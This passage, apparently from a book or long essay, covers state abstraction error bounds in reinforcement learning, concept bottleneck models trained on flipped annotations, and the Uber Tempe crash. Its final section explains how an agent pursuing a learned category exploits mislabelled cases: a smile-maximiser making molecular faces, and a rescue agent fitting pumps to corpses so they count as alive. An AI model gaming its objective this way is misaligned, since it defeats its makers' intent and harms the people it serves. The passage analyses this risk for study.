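R is the immediate reward, *s′* is a possible next state, and V(*s′*) is the discounted total the agent can expect from there. The *optimal* action value assumes that the agent makes the best possible choices afterwards. An error in V(*s′*) affects the value of every action that might lead to *s′*, then the value of actions that lead to the states where those actions are available, and so on. In *Modular self-organization*, Scherrer (2018) finds that how strongly an error in one category affects the value of another depends on the discounted probability of reaching the first from the second. If a category is two steps away, the agent has an even chance of reaching it, and the discount factor *g* is 0.9, an error of 1 in that category can shift the earlier value by 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405.

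*State aggregation* means treating several states as one. For example, the label "pulseless" merges the states "warm casualty" and "chilled casualty". The merged state gets a weighted average of its members' rewards and transition probabilities. The agent solves the smaller problem that results, then takes the same action in every member state.

### When merging costs nothing

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent in a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's left-right position doesn't matter, so it can merge the squares in each row into one state. In a similar grid with ten rows and four columns, this reduces 40 states to ten, and the agent does as well as before.

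Li, Walsh and Littman identified five conditions under which an agent might merge states exactly. Abel lists them from strictest to loosest. Any states that meet one condition also meet all the looser ones.

| What the merged states must share | Does the agent keep an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chance of moving to each category | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes |
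| Optimal action values for every action | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) give the example of a dishwashing robot, which meets the strictest condition if it ignores the wallpaper. But sharing the same immediate reward isn't enough to justify merging two states. They also mention CartPole, a standard test in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each moment, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities. A program that merged an upright, still pole with an upright pole that is swinging fast would not predict that the second one will fall.

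The last row of the table is less obvious. Suppose the rescue agent can reach only one of two cabins, each with one casualty. The chance of recovery is 0.9 in the far cabin and 0.3 in the near one. If the agent merges the two cases because "treat" is the best action in both, it estimates a 0.6 chance of recovery for each casualty and goes to the near cabin because the walk is shorter. The agent can still follow the best policy, which is to go to the far cabin and treat the casualty there, but the averaged estimates make that policy look worse than going to the near cabin.

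Exact matches may not exist. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman generated a random problem with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal action values. An agent also has to solve the original problem to know those values, which defeats much of the purpose of merging states. So in practice agents merge states that are only similar.

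### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent's model gets every transition probability right but each reward wrong by up to *e*. The agent uses the model to estimate the value of some policy. The immediate reward contributes an error of at most *e*, the next one at most *g* × *e*, and the one after that at most *g*² × *e*. The total error is at most

*e* + *ge* + *g*²*e* + … = *e*/(1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.01, this is 0.1 out of a possible 10.

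Now suppose the rewards are right but the transition probabilities are not. Let *d* be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. If *d* is 0.01, the model puts up to 1 percent of its probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state could be worth up to 1/(1 − *g*) more or less than the right one, because all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − *g*). So the error in a single prediction can change an action's value by up to *gd*/(1 − *g*). The agent makes such a prediction at every step, and summing the discounted errors over all steps divides this bound by 1 − *g* again, giving *gd*/(1 − *g*)².

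With both kinds of error, the estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most

*e*/(1 − *g*) + *gd*/(1 − *g*)²

This assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 in both the model and the world, that *e* and *d* are limits for every state and action, and that the agent evaluates the same policy in both. A result of this kind is called a *simulation lemma*. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

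| Discount factor *g* | Largest possible total | Limit on the error if *e* = 0.01 | Limit on the error if *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The reward error never exceeds 1 percent of the largest possible total, however far ahead the agent looks. The limit on the transition error rises from 1 percent of that total to 99 percent as the horizon grows. So over a long horizon, it is much more important for categories to predict what happens next than to predict the immediate reward.

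The square also follows from how errors build up over time. After *t* steps, up to *t* × *d* of the probability may be in the wrong place, and the agent collects a reward at each step. If only the final state matters, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps instead. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) finds that in this case the value error after *H* steps is at most the error in judging the final state plus *H* × *d*, where the second term can't exceed 1. Ten predictions that are each wrong by up to 0.02 add at most 0.2, and the error in judging the final state is added only once.

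The figure of 99 in the table is too pessimistic. The model's predicted path can't leave the true path again once it has left, but the derivation above keeps adding new departures at the full rate. The chance that the two paths are still together after *t* steps is at least (1 − *d*)^*t*. Using this probability lowers the bound from 99 to about 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error and can't be improved without further assumptions.

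The derivation also assumes that the states the model confuses may differ in value as much as any two states can. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a number *L* that limits how quickly value changes between states that the agent represents as close together. Their limit on the value error is

(reward error + *g* × *L* × transition error)/(1 − *g*)

Here the transition error depends on how far the predicted next state is from the actual one, so smaller mistakes add less error. If *L* doesn't grow with the horizon, neither term in the formula grows with the horizon's square. A rescue agent that often predicts the wrong hair colour will still value its plans correctly, but it may misvalue them if it often predicts "warm" for a casualty who will be chilled.

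### The loss from acting on merged states

An agent with inaccurate values may still choose the best actions. Abel and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on the reward the agent loses by following the merged problem's best policy in the original problem. They assume that rewards are again between 0 and 1 and that the optimal value of each action differs by at most *e* between merged states. The argument below uses *g* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01.

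The merged problem averages over states whose action values differ by up to 0.01. This error can recur at every step, so the action values it gives are within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 of the true ones. The agent may then underrate the best action by 0.1 and overrate a worse one by 0.1, so a single choice can cost it up to 0.2. It may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. In general, the loss is at most

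2*e*/(1 − *g*)²

Abel later wrote the bound as 2*e*Rmax/(1 − *g*)², where Rmax is the largest reward, here 1.

A bound of 2 is informative when the agent can lose at most 10. But if *e* is 0.1, the bound is 20, which is more than the agent can lose, so it rules nothing out. The bound becomes uninformative once *e* reaches (1 − *g*)/2, which is 0.05 when *g* is 0.9 and 0.005 when *g* is 0.99.

An agent rarely knows the optimal action values in advance, so it might instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also bound the loss in this case. Their bound has (1 − *g*)³ in the denominator, and it grows with the number of states because small errors in the probability of reaching each category can add up across many categories. With 100 states and *g* at 0.9, differences of 0.0001 give a bound of 18, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 10.

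### Worst cases and typical cases

These bounds apply to every problem that meets their assumptions, including one in which all the errors at every step are in the same direction and each leads to a bad choice. A low bound therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the bound is high.

Abel and colleagues compared the bound with actual losses in five small simulated problems, with *g* at 0.95. In one of them, Taxi, the agent picks up passengers on a grid and drives them to their destinations. When *e* was between 0.02 and 0.025, the agent planned over fewer states and lost no reward. The bound for those values allows a loss of 16 to 20, and 20 is the highest total discounted reward possible with this discount factor.

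Performance in Taxi fell sharply with more merging. The researchers attribute this to the agent earning a reward only for completing the task, so it gets nothing once it has lost a distinction it needs for that. In the random problem, where many policies are nearly as good as the best one, performance declined gradually. How much a missing distinction lowers performance therefore depends on whether the agent has a good way to proceed without it.

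These experiments can't show how well an agent does with categories it has learned from limited experience, because the researchers first solved each problem and then used the true optimal values to decide which states to merge. Errors from a wrong category are less likely to cancel out than random errors. For example, the rescue agent underestimates the chances of every chilled person it meets, so its loss grows as it meets more of them.

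### Categories with the wrong representatives

*An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2026) gives a bound on the error in the values that an agent computes from merged states. If the optimal values of states in the same category differ by at most *e*, the computed values are wrong by at most *e*/(1 − *g*). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this for hard labels in 1996, and the new proof also covers soft labels. The new proof requires that every state the agent uses as an example of a category has some probability of belonging to that category.

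Li and Bertsekas show what can happen otherwise, in an example with costs instead of rewards. There are two states, and the agent can never leave the one it is in. The first state costs 0 at every step, and the second costs 1. With *g* at 0.9, their true total costs are 0 and 10. The agent has two categories, A and B. It uses the first state to represent A but classifies it as B, and it uses the second to represent B but classifies it as A. A rescue agent would make a similar mistake if it learned what happens to "warm" casualties from the records of chilled ones, and vice versa.

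To value the free state, the agent looks up B and finds the costly state, so it counts a cost of 1. It then classifies the costly state as A, finds the free state, and counts a cost of 0. It keeps alternating and gets a total of 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + … = 5.3. For the costly state, it gets 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.73 + … = 4.7. The agent therefore assigns a higher cost to the free state than to the costly one. Yet each category contains only one state, so *e* is 0. Without the requirement about representatives, the formula would imply that the agent's values are exactly right.

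The requirement is easy to meet, but the resulting bound may not be useful. Suppose the agent uses soft labels that give each state a 0.99 probability of belonging to its proper category and a 0.01 probability of belonging to the other. Both categories now contain both states to some degree, so *e* is 10 and the bound is 100, ten times the largest possible cost. The actual error is about 0.85. Li and Bertsekas acknowledge that their bound "can be quite poor", because it depends on which states might belong to a category but not on how likely they are to belong.

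### A minimum error

Sometimes no method can value states accurately from what the agent observes. For example, a warm casualty and a chilled one can give the same pulse reading. Zhang and colleagues study *block* decision processes, in which the agent doesn't see states directly but each observation can come from only one state, so in principle the agent can always work out which state it is in.

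When different states produce the same observation, Zhang and colleagues find that the average error in the agent's values is at least

(smallest difference between two unequal state values) × (chance of identifying the wrong state)

For a rescue agent that treats everyone, treatment is worth −10 for a warm person and 40 for a chilled one, a difference of 50. An agent that knows only that the person has no pulse can do no better than guess "warm", which is wrong one time in ten. The average error is therefore at least 50 × 0.1 = 5 however the agent uses the pulse reading, and it needs a thermometer to get below that.

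Zhang and colleagues only sketch their proof, and they average over the states that one fixed policy visits. Their result also covers only errors in the agent's estimates, which need not lead to wrong choices. For example, if treatment cost 60, the agent would still misjudge its value for individual people, but it would correctly treat nobody.

### Why the past starts to matter

Merging can also break the Markov property. Suppose the agent in Abel's hallway merges the squares of just one row. If it enters that row from the third column and keeps going forward, it will come out in the same column. But the merged state doesn't record the column, so a model that uses only the current state has to spread its prediction over all the columns. An agent that remembered its previous state could predict better.

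This doesn't matter in the hallway, because every column leads to the exit equally well. It would matter to a rescue agent that first labels people "in the snow" or "indoors" and later relabels them "pulseless". Suppose everyone it finds in the snow is chilled and everyone indoors is warm. With treatment, a pulseless person from the snow has a 0.5 chance of recovery and one from indoors has none, but an agent using only the current label would estimate 0.05 for both. It could recover the distinction by remembering the earlier label, without a new category or a thermometer. If it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant, it will discard the earlier label.

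Losing the Markov property makes learning harder because many methods rely on it. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024), which is about evaluating one policy with data from another, gives this as a reason to choose merges that preserve the structure of the original process. But an agent can still do nearly as well as possible without the property. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves limits on the loss for some merges that don't preserve it, and warns that a coarse set of categories without such a guarantee can leave an agent arbitrarily worse off.

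### Averages that depend on the agent's policy

The figures for a merged state are averages over its member states, so they depend on how much weight each member gets. For an agent that learns from experience, the natural weight is the probability of being in that member state when the agent observes the category, which is the weight *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) uses. This probability depends on where the agent goes and what it does there. An agent that mostly searches the glacier will have more chilled people in its "pulseless" category than one that mostly searches villages.

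If the merged states have similar optimal action values, the weights hardly matter. Any average of numbers within 0.01 of one another is within 0.01 of each of them, which is why Abel and colleagues' bound holds for all weights. But when treatment is worth −10 for one member of the category and 40 for another, the weights determine whether it looks worthwhile.

The agent's policy then affects the averages it is based on. In the colder valley, the agent expected the 20 percent recovery rate from outdoors to hold in the heated hut too, so it moved everyone there, but most of the chilled people warmed up while they waited.

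Suppose the agent notices that the recovery rate has dropped and updates its single average to 5 percent. Treatment costs 6 in the hut and 10 outdoors, so it now looks like a loss of 1 per person in the hut and 5 outdoors. The agent therefore stops treating anyone, even though treating people outdoors would still be worth 10 per person. Both averages were accurate for the policy the agent was following when it measured them, so checking the records would reveal no mistake.

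## Systems whose later steps see only the label

An agent that finds no mistake in its records can still look at the casualties again. In some systems the later steps can't do this, because they receive only labels. One such system is the *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network with two parts. A concept predictor turns an image of a bird into a list of named features, such as "grey back" or "curved bill". A final predictor then names the species from that list alone. If *x* is the image, *g* the concept predictor and *f* the final predictor, the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

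Engineers build networks this way so that people can see the reasons for an answer and correct them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user changing "has stripe" from yes to no, which can change the answer from "zebra" to "horse".

The design also lets an experimenter isolate the effect of wrong concepts. An ordinary network that gets the colour of a bird's back wrong can still use everything else in the image. In a bottleneck model, the final predictor uses only the listed features, as though the rest of the image added no information about the species. The experimenter can therefore corrupt or correct the features without changing the images or species names, and see how the answers change.

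### Flipping the annotations

Park and colleagues used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species annotated for 112 yes-or-no features. Before training, they flipped each annotation with a fixed probability. In the main experiments they trained the two parts separately, so the final predictor also learned from the flipped annotations.

| Annotations flipped | Features correct | Species correct | Species correct after someone corrects every feature |
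|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

When 40 percent of the annotations were flipped, feature accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and species-name accuracy fell by 70 points. Random guessing would name 0.5 percent of the birds correctly.

Flipping 40 percent of the annotations is a severe test, because flipping half would leave them with no information. If half the birds have a feature, a correct annotation gives 1 bit of information about it. An annotation with a 10 percent chance of being flipped gives 0.53 bits, and one with a 40 percent chance gives only 0.03.

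The researchers also tried flipping only the species names, which did little harm. Flipping only the features did almost as much damage as flipping both. The researchers suggest that the final predictor is little affected by wrong species names because it only computes weighted sums of the features, which makes it too simple to memorise many individual mistakes.

The last column of the table shows that the flipped annotations also damaged the final predictor, which had learned the wrong connections between features and species. Even with every feature correct, the model trained on 40 percent flipped annotations identified only 53.1 percent of the birds, fewer than the clean model identified without any corrections. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, the final predictor gave almost no weight to "grey back", which had been among the most useful features before.

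### Why 85 percent accuracy can be nearly useless

Most birds lack most of the features on the list, so a model can score well by marking every feature absent. If a bird has 20 of the 112 features, this model is right about the other 92, or 82 percent. But it gives the final predictor the same list for every bird, so the predictor can't tell the birds apart.

The errors in the experiment were also very uneven. Park and colleagues called a feature susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23 percent of the 112 features were susceptible. When they flipped 40 percent of annotations, the model's accuracy was 39.6 percent on susceptible features and 98.6 percent on the others. Similar features were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, so the pattern was not just due to chance.

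Rare features may be especially hard to learn. If 10 percent of photographs show a feature and 40 percent of annotations are flipped, the annotations will mark it present in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42 percent of photographs. Only one in seven of those photographs shows it. Yet a rare feature can be the best clue to a species. For 189 of the 200 species, the five features that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

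A model trained on correct annotations can get some features wrong and still predict correctly, because its features are partly redundant. Suppose two species differ in five features, and the final predictor chooses the species that matches at least three of them. If each feature has an independent 3.5 percent chance of being wrong, as in the clean model, the predictor will choose the wrong species only 0.04 percent of the time. If that chance rises to 14.6 percent, the average error after 40 percent of annotations are flipped, the predictor will be wrong 2.5 percent of the time. But if all five features are susceptible, with a 60.4 percent chance of error each, it will be wrong 69 percent of the time. The average accuracy across the model's whole list of features could be 85.4 percent in both of the last two cases.

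This arithmetic overestimates the accuracy of the clean model, which still misnames a quarter of the birds. Each species has to be told apart from many others, some of which differ from it in only one or two features, and a blurred photograph can spoil several features at once. But redundancy is consistent with another of Park and colleagues' results. When they gave a clean model wrong values for a few features, it lost little accuracy, whereas models trained on flipped annotations lost much more from the same mistakes.

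### A collection with more pictures per category

The researchers repeated the experiment with AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 features. Flipping 30 percent of annotations reduced the share of animals named correctly by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 51 for the birds. At 40 percent, the share fell from 86.5 to 41.9 percent, still far above the 4.0 percent for birds.

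Feature accuracy fell only from 78.5 to 75.3 percent. Even the clean AwA2 model was less accurate about features than the worst bird model, yet it identified its animals correctly far more often. Average feature accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm wrong labels will do in a different task.

One likely reason for the difference is that AwA2 has fewer categories and more photographs of each. The bird collection has about 30 training photographs per species. If all 30 show a feature and each annotation has a 40 percent chance of being flipped, there is about a 10 percent chance that most of the annotations will be wrong. AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, so random flips would almost never outnumber the correct annotations.

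### Correcting the uncertain features

When a person can check only a few features, correcting the most susceptible ones works well. Fixing one could raise accuracy by about 10 points when 20 or 30 percent of annotations were flipped. But finding those features requires comparison with a clean model, which the person would use instead if they had one.

Park and colleagues therefore chose the features for which the concept predictor's predictions were least certain. A feature with a predicted probability of 0.5 would come before one with 0.98. The table gives the percentage of bird species the model named correctly after a person corrected five or ten features.

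| Annotations flipped | How the person chose features | No corrections | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | At random | 50.3 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| 20% | Least certain | 50.3 | 71.2 | 82.0 |
| 40% | At random | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 40% | Least certain | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

With 20 percent of annotations flipped, ten well-chosen corrections raised accuracy above the 74.3 percent that the clean model reached without corrections. The clean model reached 87.0 percent with ten corrections, so the flipped annotations still reduced accuracy. With 40 percent flipped, choosing corrections well helped little, because the final predictor had learned so little about what the features meant.

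The researchers also tried training with *sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for network settings that still work well after small changes. This makes the network less likely to fit individual wrong annotations. It raised the share of birds named correctly from 50.4 to 54.2 percent with 20 percent of annotations flipped, and from 4.0 to 5.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. On AwA2 with 40 percent flipped, it raised the share of animals named correctly from 41.9 to 46.5 percent, although the accuracy of the features rose by only 0.6 points.

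The method also raised accuracy on the bird data when no annotations were flipped, from 74.3 to 79.0 percent. This gain was slightly larger than the one with 20 percent flipped, so much of the method's benefit may come from better training in general rather than from resistance to wrong labels. Combining the method with ten corrections of uncertain features gave 85.1 percent accuracy when 20 percent of annotations were flipped, but only 12.4 percent when 40 percent were flipped.

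### Training both parts together

The drop to 4.0 percent is partly due to training the two parts separately. Park and colleagues also trained them together, adjusting the concept predictor to reduce errors in both the features and the species. With 40 percent of the bird annotations flipped, this model identified the species correctly 50.1 percent of the time. But it was right about the features only 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.4 percent for the separately trained model.

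A model trained in this way can do better at the task when its features stop matching their names. If a high value for "grey back" helps the final predictor recognise a sparrow, training can push the value up whether or not the back is grey. The model's answers improve, but a person who reads the list of features to learn the reasons for an answer will be misled.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, also train both parts together and try to make the features less sensitive to wrong annotations. They point out that training can create wrong annotations even when the annotators made no mistakes. For example, engineers often crop photographs at random to add variety, and a cropped picture may keep the annotation "long tail" after the tail has been cropped out.

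Ordinary training treats every annotation as correct. If the model gives an annotation probability *p*, it adjusts towards that annotation in proportion to 1 − *p*. Penaloza and colleagues assume only that the annotation is better than a guess drawn from the model's own predictions. If the guess matches the annotation, the model doesn't adjust. The guess differs with probability 1 − *p*, so the average adjustment is proportional to (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 0.9, this factor is 0.01, compared with 0.1 in ordinary training.

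The researchers prove that wrong annotations disturb this training less than they disturb ordinary training, measured by the size of the adjustments. The proof relies on the new adjustments being smaller, so halving every adjustment in ordinary training would satisfy the same inequality. The method also keeps most of the adjustment from annotations that the model strongly doubts. If *p* is 0.1, the adjustment falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

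In one of them, the researchers flipped annotations of the birds more often where the original annotators had been less confident, at rates from 10 percent for the most confident to 40 percent for the least. The ordinary model named 73.3 percent of the species correctly, and the new one 79.3 percent. Without the added errors, the figures were 75.3 and 80.0 percent, so most of the advantage was already there, as with sharpness-aware minimization.

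The new method's uncertainty estimates were also more useful. When the researchers covered a bird in one photograph, the ordinary model gave the feature "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, as if the underparts were visibly another colour. The new model gave it 0.53. A probability like this shows a person which features to check, which is the advantage of a soft label over a hard one. Corrections still worked at most levels of random flipping, but were much less effective at 40 percent.

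### Random flips and misplaced boundaries

Random flips in training differ from a misplaced boundary because they mislabel cases in both directions, regardless of the details of each case. If someone randomly flips 40 percent of the entries in a rescue log, about 60 percent of the entries for people who could recover will still be right, and the pattern will still be visible in a large enough log. If the log follows the rule "no pulse, therefore dead", all the entries for the chilled people are wrong, and training a model on a longer log makes it more confident of the wrong answer.

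Looking for uncertain labels doesn't help with this kind of error either. A model trained on the second log would label the chilled people dead with high confidence, so their labels would be among the last that anyone checked. A person who did check them might use the same rule and leave them unchanged.

Consistent errors can harm the final answer less than random ones. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each bird species using the experts' list of features. By their measure, its annotations matched the experts' only 21.8 percent of the time. Yet a model trained on them named 68.5 percent of the birds correctly, 5.8 points below the model trained on expert annotations. Randomly flipping 10 percent of annotations lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

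The likely explanation is that ChatGPT annotated whole species, so every photograph of a species got the same mistakes. If it wrongly gives all the sparrows of one species an orange tail, "orange tail" can still help identify them. The final predictor can learn from wrong labels as long as different species get different lists of labels. But the wrong labels help only a predictor that learned the same mistakes, so a person who looks at the bird and corrects its tail to "yellow" may make the predictor's answer worse.

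Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied several bottleneck models that learned their features from other AI models instead of experts. One task was to detect whether a computer-generated scene contained a red pill shape. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained on expert annotations scored 0.99 for both its features and its answers. One trained on AI annotations scored 0.31 for its features but 0.96 for its answers. Another scored 0.24 and 0.52, so a model with poor features can still answer well, but doesn't always.

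Part of the explanation is *leakage*. The concept predictor usually passes on a graded score for each feature rather than a yes or no, and that score can carry information unrelated to the feature's name. Debole and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies faces as male or female and raises its score for "young" when the photograph includes the name of a basketball team. Leakage weakens the claim that a bottleneck isolates the effect of wrong concepts, because the final predictor may be using details the list was meant to exclude. The AI annotators in this study were fairly small models, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better.

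### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running self-driving software still in development killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software's label for her changed, which affected its predictions of where she would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the labels and predictions.

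The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with the same label and from the positions where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually continue along the lane. An object with the label "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions to predict its path.

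The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
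| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her throughout, and her positions showed that she was crossing the road. But the software discarded those positions each time it changed her label, so it kept predicting her path as though it had just detected her. A wrong but constant label might have done less harm, since the software could have used her sideways movement. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it was not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though it could sometimes predict such a crossing from the speed of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

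The delay mattered because the software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about two seconds at that speed. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was little more than 20 metres away. Braking was then suppressed for one second, a pause Uber had added to prevent sudden reactions to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

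The label was one cause among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, the woman's decision to cross there, and weak state oversight contributed. Uber's engineers had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off while their own software was driving. In a simulation by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

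After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. This fixes the later step without requiring the labels to be right. Uber also let the car brake as hard as the software permits when it can't avoid a collision, to reduce the force of the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

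## Why an agent that pursues a category finds its mislabelled cases

Uber's software had to label whatever appeared in front of the car, but other agents can influence which cases they meet. An agent that values things with a certain label has a reason to make more of them, including things that get the label by mistake. It can then end up making almost only mislabelled things, even if the boundary is right about almost every other case.

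In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what the simple machines had learned into more intelligent machines, as what those machines value. Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, and Yudkowsky explained his disagreement in *Magical Categories* (2008).

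### From a few smiles to a galaxy of them

Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Many different boundaries fit the same training examples.
2. These boundaries disagree about some cases that are not among the examples.
3. A powerful enough agent can create such cases.
4. Some of them are cheap to make and worthless to the people who set the goal.

A small case shows why so many boundaries fit the same examples. If drawings differ only in three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of drawing. A boundary puts each kind in or out of the category, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible boundaries. Labelled examples of five kinds leave three kinds undecided, so 2³ = 8 boundaries fit all the examples. Yudkowsky does the same calculation for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of possible boundaries is 2 raised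 to the power of that number. No realistic number of examples could single out one boundary, so a learning program has to favour some boundaries from the start, a preference called its *inductive bias*.

In his example, the training set has three smiles marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. Later the system meets galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. One boundary that fits the training set accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts the molecular ones. The system's inductive bias determines which one it learns, but the correct boundary depends on what its makers value. Someone sorting paintings, for example, could reasonably count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

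Yudkowsky also imagines training a system on photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling the photographs never had to consider someone who still breathes after losing most of her brain. Their labels contain no information about such a person, and adding a million more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

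The two examples differ in how easily people could repair the training set. Almost anyone who saw a molecular smiley face would say it isn't what Hibbard meant, so adding one labelled example would help. People who agreed about every Greek photograph could still disagree about Schiavo, and they would have to settle that disagreement before labelling her.

Testing a system on fresh examples may not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story in which the US Army trained a neural network on 100 photographs, half of them showing camouflaged tanks. The network then classified another 100 correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. In both sets, the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found a source for the story, and a commenter on *Magical Categories*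 who tried to trace it suspects it is a legend, because the details keep changing. The reasoning holds even if the story is false, because a test can't distinguish two boundaries unless it includes a case they classify differently.

Another commenter points out that a machine built to maximise paperclips would have the same trouble, even though paperclips are a simpler category than happiness. If it learned what a paperclip is from photographs, it might accept a piece of foil that looks like one but can't hold paper.

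### A million counterfeits

Suppose a machine has 1,000 dollars to spend, and its goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. It can make a person smile by giving them something they like, which costs one dollar. Its classifier is right about every object that existed when its makers tested it, but would also label a tiny model of a smiling face as a smile. Nobody had made such a model at the time of the tests. Each model costs a tenth of a cent.

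| How the machine spends 1,000 dollars | Smiles by its own count | People smiling |
|---|---|---|
| All on people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half on people, half on models | 500,500 | 500 |
| All on models | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The machine makes a million model faces, and none of them pleases anyone. If one object in a million is a model face, an agent that uses the same classifier only to sort the objects it comes across makes one mistake per million objects. Both agents use the same boundary, but the machine chooses its cases, so everything it makes is a mistake.

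An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that pursues the category will be wrong. The rate depends on how common each kind of case is, and the agent can change that. In the heated hut example, the agent also changed the mix of people without a pulse, but by accident. Here the agent has a reason to increase the share of mislabelled cases, because they are the easiest way to get what it values.

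The price difference can be small. If a model cost 1.10 dollars, the machine would spend everything on people. At 0.99 dollars, it would make 1,010 models and no one would smile. Making the machine value each extra smile less than the one before wouldn't help, because it would still buy smiles in the cheaper form.

Rare mistakes can still be easy to find. Suppose the agent tries designs at random, and one in 10,000 is a cheap counterfeit that the classifier accepts.

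| Designs the agent tries | Chance of finding at least one counterfeit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A stronger agent searches further, so it can find something wrongly included in the category that a weaker agent with the same boundary would miss, and do worse for its makers as a result. Real agents rarely search at random, and one that understood how its classifier worked might find such a case much sooner than a random search would.

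A system can shift to producing tiny faces even if it can't tell them from human smiles. It only needs to detect that one production method yields more accepted items per dollar. This answers a good objection from one commenter on the essay, who argues that such a system can't aim for tiny faces only, so it should go on producing both.

The agent seeks out only the things that its classifier wrongly accepts, because it gains nothing from things the classifier wrongly rejects. The rescue agent wrongly excludes the ten chilled people from "alive", so it leaves them in the snow, but it has no reason to chill more people.

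If the rescue agent pursues the label "alive", a different weakness in its pulse rule matters more. Suppose it counts 100 for each person it can record as alive, and a small pump that makes a dead person's arteries throb costs 1. The agent then values fitting a pump at 99 and treating a chilled person at only 40. It fits pumps to all 100 people and credits itself with 9,900. It has actually spent 100 and saved nobody, and the ten people who had an even chance of recovery have lost that chance. Mountain rescuers never had to check whether a pulse came from a pump, so years of correct records would not have revealed this weakness.

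### Good behaviour while the agent is weak

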